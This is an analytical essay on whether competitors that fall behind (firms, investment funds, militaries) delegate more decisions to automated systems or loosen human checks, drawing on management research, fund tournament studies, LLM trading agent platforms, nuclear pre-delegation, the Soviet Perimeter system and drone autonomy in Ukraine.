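In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) used a frequent Census survey to track AI use from September 2023 to February 2024, when the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% to 5.4%. Firms using AI were performing better overall than other firms and were more likely to be hiring.

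These surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and AI use has spread widely since. They are also weak evidence about cause, because AI may have helped some firms do well, and successful firms can more easily afford to experiment. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with a general rush to AI by struggling firms.

The bigger problem is that the surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it checks AI's decisions. The argument about trailing firms depends on which decisions AI makes unchecked, so a survey to test it would need questions about what share of AI decisions a person reviews and who can reverse them.

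### Firms that miss their targets

Management researchers have studied for decades how companies respond to disappointing results. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March argued that managers set a target and search for new ways of doing things mainly when results fall short of it, rather than constantly looking for the best possible course. The target can be based on the firm's own past results or those of similar firms.

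The choice of reference point matters for laggards. A common formula for a target based on past results is

Aₜ = w · Aₜ₋₁ + (1 − w) · Pₜ₋₁,

where A is the target, P is performance and w is the weight that managers give to the old target. Suppose w is one half and a firm with a target of 10 starts earning 6 a year. Its shortfall is 4 in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. The managers get used to the lower result, and the pressure to try something new fades, although the firm is as far behind its rivals as before. If they compare themselves with rivals instead, the shortfall stays at 4.

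A company can trail its rivals for years without feeling behind, while a leader whose growth has slowed feels under pressure. OpenAI or Waymo could miss one of its own targets and loosen its checks while still in first place.

Greve (1998), in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change*, tested the theory on American radio stations. Changing format, say from rock to news, is risky because a station may lose its listeners without gaining others. Stations became less likely to change format as their audience rose above its past level or that of comparable stations. This fits both trailing stations taking risks and leading stations protecting what they have. A format change is visible and deliberate, unlike a gradual decision to check fewer of an AI system's results.

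Not every firm that falls short takes more risk. In *Less Likely to Fail* (2006), Audia and Greve studied Japanese shipbuilders deciding whether to expand their factories. Poor results made small firms less likely to expand, but in large firms they had no such effect or made expansion more likely. A failed expansion is more likely to ruin a small firm than a large one, so managers of small firms put survival ahead of catching up. Psychologists describe a similar rigidity in response to threat.

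For AI, this suggests looking for gambles among well-funded companies that have fallen behind. Uber fit that description in 2017, when it was losing a great deal of money but could still raise more. Meta also fits, but its safety grade improved. A small developer such as Mistral has less room for a costly failure, and its last place in the index may be due more to a staff shortage, or to leaders who play down the dangers of advanced AI, than to a decision to take risks. None of these studies of company targets measured how closely people supervised an automated system, so they show when managers tend to accept risk, but not whether they would do so by loosening that supervision.

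## Investment funds that trail their rivals

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, have become the standard setting for testing whether trailing competitors take more risk. Funds publish their returns, and rating firms group similar funds into categories, so a manager can check every day how a fund compares with its rivals, whereas a company may not know how it compares with its own. Economists can also see how much risk a fund takes from how much its returns vary.

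### How investors' money creates a tournament

Fund managers earn more in fees when their funds attract new money. Chen and colleagues found that the top 5% of funds in a category attracted new money worth nearly 12% of their size over the following year, and that inflows rose most sharply with rank within the top fifth. For a $1 billion fund that charges 1% a year, that is about $1.2 million in extra annual fees. Lower-ranked funds attract much less new money by climbing the same number of places.

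Thresholds make the rewards steeper still. Funds that the rating firm Morningstar gives five stars, its top rating, receive much more new money than funds with four. A manager ranked just below such a threshold has a lot to gain from a lucky second half of the year.

### The search for losers who gamble

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks reasoned that fund managers who were behind at midyear would take more risk in the second half of the year. They compared each fund's volatility (how much its returns swing) before and after midyear. Trailing funds increased their volatility relative to leading funds.

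Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily instead of monthly returns and found no evidence that trailing funds took more risk. Other researchers found that trailing funds took more risk in some years and less in others.

Over half a year, monthly returns give a much less precise estimate of a fund's volatility than daily returns do. If returns follow a bell curve, an estimate from the six monthly returns is typically off by about 30%, compared with about 6% for an estimate from 125 daily returns.

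Comparing losers with winners also cannot show which group changed its behaviour. Suppose both start with a volatility of 20%. If the losers then move to 21%, or the winners to 19%, the losers end up one percentage point more volatile than the winners. Brown and his co-authors took the difference as a sign that losers were taking more risk, but winners reducing risk to protect their lead would produce the same difference.

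### Leaders locking in

Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a third group, the funds in the middle. Their data cover US share funds from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly records in 288 contests, one per year for each of 12 fund categories. They compared each fund's annualised volatility from July to December with that from January to June.

Outside the crisis year of 2008, funds in the middle three-fifths cut their volatility by about 1.98 percentage points in the second half of the year. Funds in the top fifth cut theirs by 0.421 points more than the middle group did, and funds in the bottom fifth by 0.337 points more. Trailing funds therefore cut their risk less than leaders did, as the 1996 study would predict, but the difference was only 0.08 points, compared with average fund volatility of 20%.

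Two further tests support the idea that leading funds cut risk to protect their position. In Chen and colleagues' model, only a comfortable lead is worth protecting, and the same lead is safer when less of the year remains. The next table divides the top fifth of funds by rank and compares each part's change in volatility with that of middle-ranked funds. One comparison starts in July and the other in December, with rankings updated to the month before.

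| Rank when the comparison starts | Extra change from July (points) | Extra change from December (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | +0.01 | −1.14 |
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.27 |

Funds just inside the top fifth hardly changed their risk, while those far ahead cut it a lot. By December, funds with a medium-sized lead were cutting it too. Trailing funds taking more risk could not have produced this pattern, because the table compares leaders with funds in the middle.

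Part of the cut in risk may have been unrelated to the funds' rankings. Funds that took unusual risks from January to June were more likely to end June near the top or the bottom. If their risk then drifted back to normal, both ends of the ranking would show a cut, and the most extreme funds would show the largest. Chen and colleagues reply that a fund's distance from the cut-off mattered more at the top than at the bottom, which drift alone would not explain. This supports the idea that leading funds were locking in their positions, but it leaves open how much of the laggards' cut was deliberate.

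Chen and colleagues suggest that managers near the bottom cut risk because they fear being fired. Funds further behind cut risk by more, which fits this explanation. Late in the year, the difference between trailing and middle-ranked funds disappeared, but that is not the increase in risk that gambling would produce.

### A gamble that needs no AI

Adding risk costs a fund manager almost nothing. Chen and colleagues mention futures contracts, which let a fund bet on prices with much less money than it would need to buy the shares. A trailing manager could buy some within minutes, and so has little need to hand decisions to an AI system just to widen the range of results.

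A leader can buy the same futures, however, so AI would offer trailing funds a special advantage if it found unusual trades.

### Which funds gain from AI

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, measured how far fund companies rely on tools such as ChatGPT. They concentrated on hedge funds, which face fewer rules than mutual funds. They had ChatGPT read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and answer 14 questions, such as whether the company expected to hire more people. They then checked how well five ordinary financial measures explained each fund company's trades in a quarter. Their measure of reliance is how much better the explanation became when they added ChatGPT's answers.

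By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies used generative AI in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. Companies that relied on it earned 2% to 4% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that did not. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals returned an average of 2.57% per quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that went against them.

The gains were significant only for large, older and more active hedge fund companies. Companies that had advertised for AI specialists before ChatGPT appeared gained far more than others. Whether a company's previous quarter was good or bad made no significant difference to its gains.

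Adopting a tool that raises average returns by 2% to 4% is an investment rather than a gamble. If large companies benefit most, AI may also widen the gap between them and smaller rivals.

Other fund companies also increased their use of generative AI, but generally did not earn more from it. Their unadjusted returns fell as they relied on it more, although one risk-adjusted measure improved slightly. Generative AI is a more plausible gamble for these companies, provided it also widens their range of results.

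The finding does not extend to every kind of AI. In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, the 10% of mutual funds that traded most on machine-learning signals beat the 10% that traded least on them by 2.4% to 3.0% a year. Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, used job advertisements from 2017 to 2022 to estimate how many AI specialists fund companies employed. The 20% of funds with the largest share of these specialists earned 2.89% more a year than the 20% with the smallest.

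Relying on AI is also different from delegating decisions to it. Sheng and colleagues measure whether a fund's trades follow the kind of information that ChatGPT extracts, not who makes the trading decisions. A fund whose analysts debate a ChatGPT summary at length before trading could score the same as one that lets the model trade alone.

### Small funds with few rules

The Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body for hedge funds and similar managers, surveyed 150 fund managers in the first half of 2025. Of these, 95% said they used generative AI, and the largest managers used it for a wider range of tasks than the rest (*Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’*, 2025).

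Larger firms were more likely to restrict the use of generative AI. According to AIMA's *Charting the course*, half of the respondents at managers with less than $1 billion faced no restrictions, six times the rate at larger managers. That half was only about 30 respondents, because 60% of the sample came from managers above $1 billion.

The survey does not show that trailing funds check their AI less, because a small fund is not necessarily a trailing one. Investors rank funds by return, and a $200 million fund can top its category while a $20 billion one is near the bottom. Small firms also have fewer compliance staff to write rules, whatever their results. Testing the argument would require sorting the surveyed managers by their recent ranking.

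The restrictions managers mentioned most often were rules against typing confidential data into outside AI tools, which don't limit AI's role in trading decisions. A firm without such a rule risks leaking its secrets, but may still have a person approve every trade.

A separate 2026 survey by the consultancy Mercer comes closer to measuring delegation. Of the 131 asset managers surveyed, 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy. But *Most asset managers are using AI* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that AI played little part in trading or in deciding how much of each investment to hold. Most managers, whatever their ranking, had not yet handed these decisions to AI, which is the step that the argument about laggards tries to explain.

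Managers also have reasons to adopt AI that are unrelated to their rank. In AIMA's survey, 60% of institutional investors said they would be more likely to back a hedge fund that spent a meaningful part of its budget on generative AI, though only 18 investors took part.

### Do trailing funds delegate more?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether funds that fall behind hand more decisions to AI or check its decisions less. The nearest evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Zhang found that the share of AI staff was slightly higher at funds attracting new money, which have usually done well. Job advertisements are a rough guide, however, because many funds hire people with AI skills for marketing or customer service rather than trading, as Hu notes in SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025).

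Existing data could support a partial test. Sheng and colleagues' measure is quarterly, so researchers could check whether a company relies more on AI after a bad first half of the year than after a good one. Comparing each company with itself would remove fixed differences between companies in size, skill and attitude to risk.

The main obstacle is that the measure covers whole companies, while the tournament is between individual funds. A company with forty funds has both leaders and laggards. The measure would also miss a manager who used the same AI signals as before but stopped reviewing the trades. Detecting this would require the fund's own records of which orders a person approved.

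### Do AI-driven funds make the same bets?

A trailing fund needs results that differ from the leader's to catch up, so it matters whether the returns of funds that use AI move together. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied hedge funds whose strategy descriptions mention AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trades. These funds managed only about $12 billion in 2024.

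*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, gives an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of pairs of AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 for other funds. But an August 2025 abstract of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that AI-driven funds moved together more than others did.

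Chen, Sialm and Xu last revised the paper in May 2026, and both the new abstract and the September summary report the lower correlation. Neither gives a reason for the reversal, but a change in the comparison group might explain it. AI-driven funds cluster in macro strategies, which bet on broad movements in markets such as currencies and bonds. They could look alike when compared with all hedge funds simply because they share a strategy. The NBER summary compares funds within the same strategy category, which removes that source of similarity.

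Either way, the difference between the two correlations is too small to matter much to a laggard. In the earlier example, where the laggard is one unit behind and both competitors' results have a standard deviation of 1, the laggard wins 23.7% of the time at a correlation of 0.021 and 22.5% at 0.124.

Leung, Wong and Lu (2025), in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, used ChatGPT to search mutual fund documents for signs that managers used AI to make investment decisions. They matched 2,698 share funds with such signs to 2,374 similar funds without them, and followed both groups from January 2022 to June 2024. Trading correlation, their measure of how closely a fund's purchases and sales of an asset follow those of the rest of its group, was 0.18 for the AI-driven funds and 0.14 for the others.

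The similarity depended on what the funds used AI for. It was 0.20 among funds that used AI to predict what assets were worth, and −0.03 between those funds and AI-driven funds that used it for other purposes. Funds that used AI to gauge the market's mood traded alike, but tended to trade against AI-driven funds that did not. When markets were under stress, the mood-reading funds sold risky assets while the value-predicting funds bought them.

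Both studies can be right, because one measures the returns of US hedge funds and the other the trades of share funds worldwide. Leung and colleagues' results suggest that a trailing fund does not set itself apart just by adopting AI, but might by using it for something its rivals don't. Leung and colleagues also warn that people may still have made some of the decisions at the funds the study counted as AI-driven.

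According to the NBER summary, AI-driven hedge funds beat others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017 but had no measurable advantage afterwards. Since even the early adopters lost their advantage, a fund that trails its rivals is unlikely to catch up by adopting the AI they already use.

### Trading agents and the people who set them up

Some investors have already let AI systems trade without approving each order. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two platforms built by the researchers' own laboratory. On the first, 3,505 accounts, all using the same language model, traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. On the second, from June to August, several hundred agents traded contracts on cryptocurrency prices, mostly with pretend money at real prices.

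Owners kept some control by setting sliders from 1 to 5 for things such as risk and how often to trade, and they could add a strategy in their own words. The same team's *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes the safeguards on the first platform. Software rejected invalid trades, and owners could pause the agent or sell everything in an emergency. Owners oversaw the agent through limits set in advance and did not approve each decision.

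On the second platform, the risk slider largely determined leverage, the size of the agent's bet for each dollar put up. Each step on the slider added 0.425 to the leverage multiple, so moving from 1 to 5 added 1.7. Neither market conditions nor the agent's recent profits and losses had a comparable effect. The typical multiple was 5 overall and in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, even though the exchange was six times as likely to close a position in the most volatile markets because losses had used up the money backing it.

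Barton and colleagues conclude that such settings shape behaviour more than anything owners write, but the evidence is mixed. Agents followed an owner's text closely when it named a specific multiple. On the first platform, the slider for trading frequency limited the text's effect, but on the second, the text often overrode the slider. A safer reading is that agents do what owners clearly specify, and that the platform's designer decides which instruction takes priority when two conflict.

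A leaderboard also influenced the agents, though it ranked coins rather than competitors. Each agent saw the three coins with the biggest gains, the three with the biggest losses and the three with the most trading. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was nearly identical but not shown. Copies of the same model can react similarly to such cues. On the first platform, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour, and their portfolios grew more similar over the three weeks.

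Most owners lost money. On the first platform, the typical account ended with about half its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. On the second, 15% of agents made a profit over a week in August, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. Paying for a better model did not help much. Barton and colleagues gave three models the same 416 past trading situations and could not distinguish the quality of the models' decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another.

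Limits built into the trade worked better than asking the model to think about the danger. Among agents required to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position, those that did the calculation had positions closed this way more often than those that did not. Barton and colleagues estimate that an automatic order to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 0.39% of the position on average.

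An owner who has fallen behind can raise the risk slider in a second, but the agent hardly responds to its losses. Similarly, in the laboratory races, a sentence about boldness changed language models' choices far more than their position in the race did. Barton and colleagues recorded every change to the settings but do not report whether owners who were losing money turned up the risk.

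## Militaries that trail their rivals

An army has more to fear from a failed gamble than an investment fund does, because finishing last may mean losing its country rather than some investors.

### How far war pays by rank

Many wars end in a settlement somewhere between the two sides' aims. A country that gives up one province has lost less than a country that gives up its independence, so the losing side usually still has something to protect. But its leader may have nothing left to protect if any defeat means removal from office. This is how leaders come to gamble for resurrection, taking large risks in the hope of avoiding defeat.

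Nuclear deterrence depends even less on rank. A state can deter an attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to do unbearable damage in return. Once a state is sure of that, extra warheads add little. Deterrence therefore works like the fixed standard that Lazear and Rosen compared with a tournament. A state well above the standard has no reason to take risks to rise further, while a state that fears it is below has a strong reason to take risks to reach it, however many warheads it owns.

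Nuclear states also compete through brinkmanship, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a "competition in risk taking". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats Schelling's example of two mountaineers tied together. One can make the other give in by stepping closer to the edge, because a slip would kill both. A weaker state can win this kind of contest by accepting more danger.

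### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the late 1950s the United States had about ten times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but it was weaker in Europe, where its planners expected larger Soviet ground forces to overrun American troops. According to declassified studies described by Blair (2014), a nuclear scholar and former missile launch officer, a few Soviet weapons could also have killed American leaders and destroyed their means of sending launch orders.

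President Eisenhower responded by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as pre-delegation. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), in late 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States, and in late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands.

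The instructions for Europe covered a "major assault" on large American forces abroad and mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. As Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and infantry. This part of the record best fits the argument about laggards, because the side that expected to lose the ground war gave up some control over its most dangerous decision.

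People still made that decision, and Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The commanders could act only if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor, and their authority lapsed once they could reach one. The orders for Europe in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* are heavily censored, but they required the commander to confirm any nuclear attack on the United States through procedures the president had approved. Eisenhower also kept tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

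His successors kept the instructions despite their advisers' concerns. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that a subordinate commander might start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander could mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. President Johnson still approved a nearly identical version in 1964, on McNamara's recommendation. According to Blair's research, which the National Security Archive cites, pre-delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s.

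The United States went from far ahead of the Soviet Union in warheads to behind it, but pre-delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons continued throughout, so rank in warheads explains the policy poorly. The danger of losing the president in a surprise attack is a better explanation because it lasted the whole time.

### The Soviet dead hand

Soviet leaders feared the same kind of attack. In the 1970s their engineers devised a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to keep a sudden strike from paralysing the arsenal. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) recounts that in November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, which turned out to be a test of the system.

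Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, piece together how it was meant to work from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. The leadership switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
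4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

In this account, the machine determined who had authority, leaving people to decide whether to fire. Blair's 1993 article instead describes the launch as automatic. Some former officials have said that the Soviet Union never put a dead hand into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic one.

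Horowitz and colleagues report that Perimeter's purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not have been meant to frighten the Americans. A leader who was sure that the country could retaliate later did not have to launch at once on an unclear warning of incoming missiles. In September 1983, satellites wrongly reported five American missiles, and the warning system rated the report as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the report was as likely to be false as true and reported a malfunction. Leaders with a dependable dead hand could more easily wait in such a case. But Perimeter also added a danger of accidental war. An accidental nuclear explosion on Soviet soil during a crisis, combined with a communications failure, could have handed the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker.

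The Soviet Union and the United States solved the same problem differently because of their doctrines. Blair writes that handing launch authority to generals was "anathema" in a political culture of centralised control, so the Soviet leaders automated instead. The United States also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but a person still had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might similarly automate its nuclear forces to keep control among a few trusted people.

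Soviet leaders also used a computer program to judge whether they were falling behind. VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to warn when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it information that matched their leaders' fears, and its results then reinforced those fears. In 1983 Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise, thinking it might be cover for a real attack. A competitor that measures its position with a biased tool can end up taking a risk that its real position does not justify.

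### Why an insecure state has more reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that doubt their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. A state that trusts its existing forces gains little from faster warning or automatic launch procedures, and would still risk an accident.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a rival's chance of attacking in a given year is k(1 − r), where r is the chance that the state could retaliate. Automation raises r to r′ but adds a yearly chance a of an accidental nuclear war. If the state considers both kinds of war equally bad, it should automate when

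k(r′ − r) > a.

The table uses invented numbers, with k at 1% and a at 0.1%.

| | Confident state | Insecure state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being able to retaliate, without automation | 95% | 40% |
| Chance of being able to retaliate, with automation | 99% | 90% |
| Yearly chance of nuclear war, without automation | 0.05% | 0.60% |
| Yearly chance of nuclear war, with automation | 0.11% | 0.20% |

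Automation more than doubles the danger for the confident state and cuts it by two-thirds for the insecure one. Because automation improves the insecure state's own prospects on average, it is not a gamble in the narrow sense for that state. An accident would still be a disaster for both sides. If the rival never meant to attack, k is zero and automation only adds danger.

The argument also implies that one state's progress can push another towards automation. Horowitz and colleagues expect AI to help advanced militaries find and track mobile missiles and submarines, although they doubt that this will soon make a disarming strike possible. A rival that believes such a strike is becoming possible could still lose confidence in its ability to retaliate.

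A state might also automate to make its threats more believable. A human leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war, but a computer won't unless programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. All three studies gave some inconsistent evidence that automating the threat strengthened it further. Members of the public, but not MPs, also thought automation made accidental use more likely.

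This motive could appeal to a strong state as well as a weak one. It is also hard to act on, because a state cannot easily prove what its software will do. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window.

### What nuclear states promise now

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this agreement a valuable first step.

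Britain and France have far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but they keep them mainly on submarines that are hard to find. Their pledge therefore fits the theory, which concerns the ability to retaliate rather than the size of the arsenal. China's pledge fits less well. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials doubted they could detect a surprise attack and worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, so the theory would predict that China would be reluctant to make the pledge.

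But China can keep its promise and still automate a great deal. The promise covers the decision to use a weapon, while the AI that Horowitz and colleagues describe helps officers spot an attack and choose a response. If software filters the warnings and lists the options, the person who makes the final choice may have little left to decide. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions and are not in active talks on how to apply the principle.

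Russia fits the prediction best. Its leaders have long feared that American missile defences and precision weapons could cancel out their nuclear arsenal. In 2018 President Putin presented Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, as an answer to those defences, though there is no evidence that it can choose its own target. A Russian air force general had already said that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, while the American general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

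At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states supported a text on human control of nuclear command. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that Russia called it unnecessary and that the text was dropped. InDepthNews reports that Russia insisted on wording so hedged that it meant nothing. This behavior is consistent with wanting to keep the option of automation, but Russia had other reasons to be difficult. It alone had blocked agreement at the previous conference, after invading Ukraine. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that several countries were prepared to obstruct the 2026 conference.

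The United States, the most confident of these states by most measures, has also added AI to its nuclear forces. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses are a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to their command systems to process more information faster. All three want speed, so being behind cannot explain this part of the trend.

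### Drones that finish the attack alone

Russia and Ukraine both rely heavily on small drones that pilots steer by video link. Each side jams the other's radio signals, and pilots often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, when aim matters most.

In 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, and the defence ministry tested a way around this. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without further help from the pilot. Six passed and were recommended for purchase, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok* (2026). Brave1 said that successful hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that the operator still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode.

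Suppose a pilot hits 80% of targets while the link to the drone holds and none after losing it, and an autonomous drone hits 60% either way. If jamming cuts the link in 60% of attacks, the pilot hits 32% of targets and the autonomous drone does almost twice as well. If jamming cuts it in only 10%, the pilot hits 72% and the autonomous drone does worse. The two break even when jamming cuts the link in a quarter of attacks. Above that level, both the winning and the losing army would want autonomy.

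Ukraine has a much smaller population than Russia and has struggled to find enough soldiers, so it has more reason to replace people with machines. But in the Brave1 tests a pilot could still bring each drone to its target, so this kind of autonomy saves few pilots, though it might let less skilled pilots succeed. Drones that search for targets on their own would reduce the need for pilots more, because one person could launch many of them.

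Some Ukrainian units may be close to handing riskier decisions to AI. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, already without an operator") quotes a description of AI that spots a target a kilometre away, before the person watching can see it. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, weighs the country's survival against ethical limits, as a side facing catastrophic defeat would be expected to do.

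The most serious reported case, however, is Russian. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, in the drone's wreckage, along with unencrypted object-recognition software that revealed what the drone was looking for. Such software shows what a drone could do, but not whether an operator could still stop it. The investigators also work for a country at war with Russia, and Ukrainian officials have a reason to stress human control over their own drones. Still, this evidence does not show that the side with fewer soldiers went further in handing decisions to AI.

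Jamming explains the shared trend better than rank does. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses why jamming may be losing its effect as such guidance spreads. But an army can also keep a pilot in control under jamming. Both armies fly drones connected to their pilots by a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and adds weight, so commanders choose between the two methods according to the mission.

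McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes Russia and Ukraine as pushing each other forward. The side that is behind in drones at a given moment may copy the leader's method, much as Tesla followed Waymo in removing its safety monitors. This is not a gamble if the method already works.

### Reasons for a weaker military to automate less

Soldiers may distrust machines. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. A study of American troops who direct air strikes found that many preferred aircraft with pilots aboard because they thought a pilot whose own life was at risk would try harder. Other military personnel disputed that finding.

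Training data can also be scarce. Nobody has records of a real surprise nuclear attack to train a warning system on, and a country that has not fought recently has little footage of enemy vehicles in battle. Ukraine, by contrast, has plenty after years of war. A system trained on old examples may also fail when the enemy changes its behaviour or uses decoys, so a poorer army could pay for autonomy and lose the benefit within months.

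A chip shortage would hold some militaries back, but guiding a small drone takes little computing power. The Jetson module found in the wreckage of a Russian drone was made by an American company and reached Russia despite Western export controls. Chips matter more for the large systems that analyse intelligence or plan operations, where the United States has a big advantage.

A weaker military may also be less able to absorb mistakes, since a drone that attacks its own side's vehicles hurts a small army more than a large one.

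### The strongest military and its suppliers

If leaders avoid risk to protect their advantage, the United States should be the most cautious about delegating decisions to AI. Its rules still allow considerable delegation. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons permitted them but required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review most new weapons that could select and attack targets on their own, though the deputy defence secretary could waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon could therefore become less cautious under pressure, as AI developers can under their safety policies.

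Requiring human approval can also do little to prevent an automated system's errors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated system. Army investigators found that the Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The United States was far stronger than Iraq, so fear of losing cannot have caused this trust.

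In 2026, Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance led to a dispute over who could set limits on military AI. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and that a $200 million contract collapsed. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it.

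On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic in this way. The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Anthropic also had a narrower case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

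The leading military therefore pushed for fewer limits on AI. Its demand does not prove that it planned to let Claude choose targets, since the Pentagon's own rules would still have applied. It may simply have refused to let a contractor decide how it fights. American officials also describe AI as a race with China, and a leader that expects a rival to catch up may act much like a military that is already behind.
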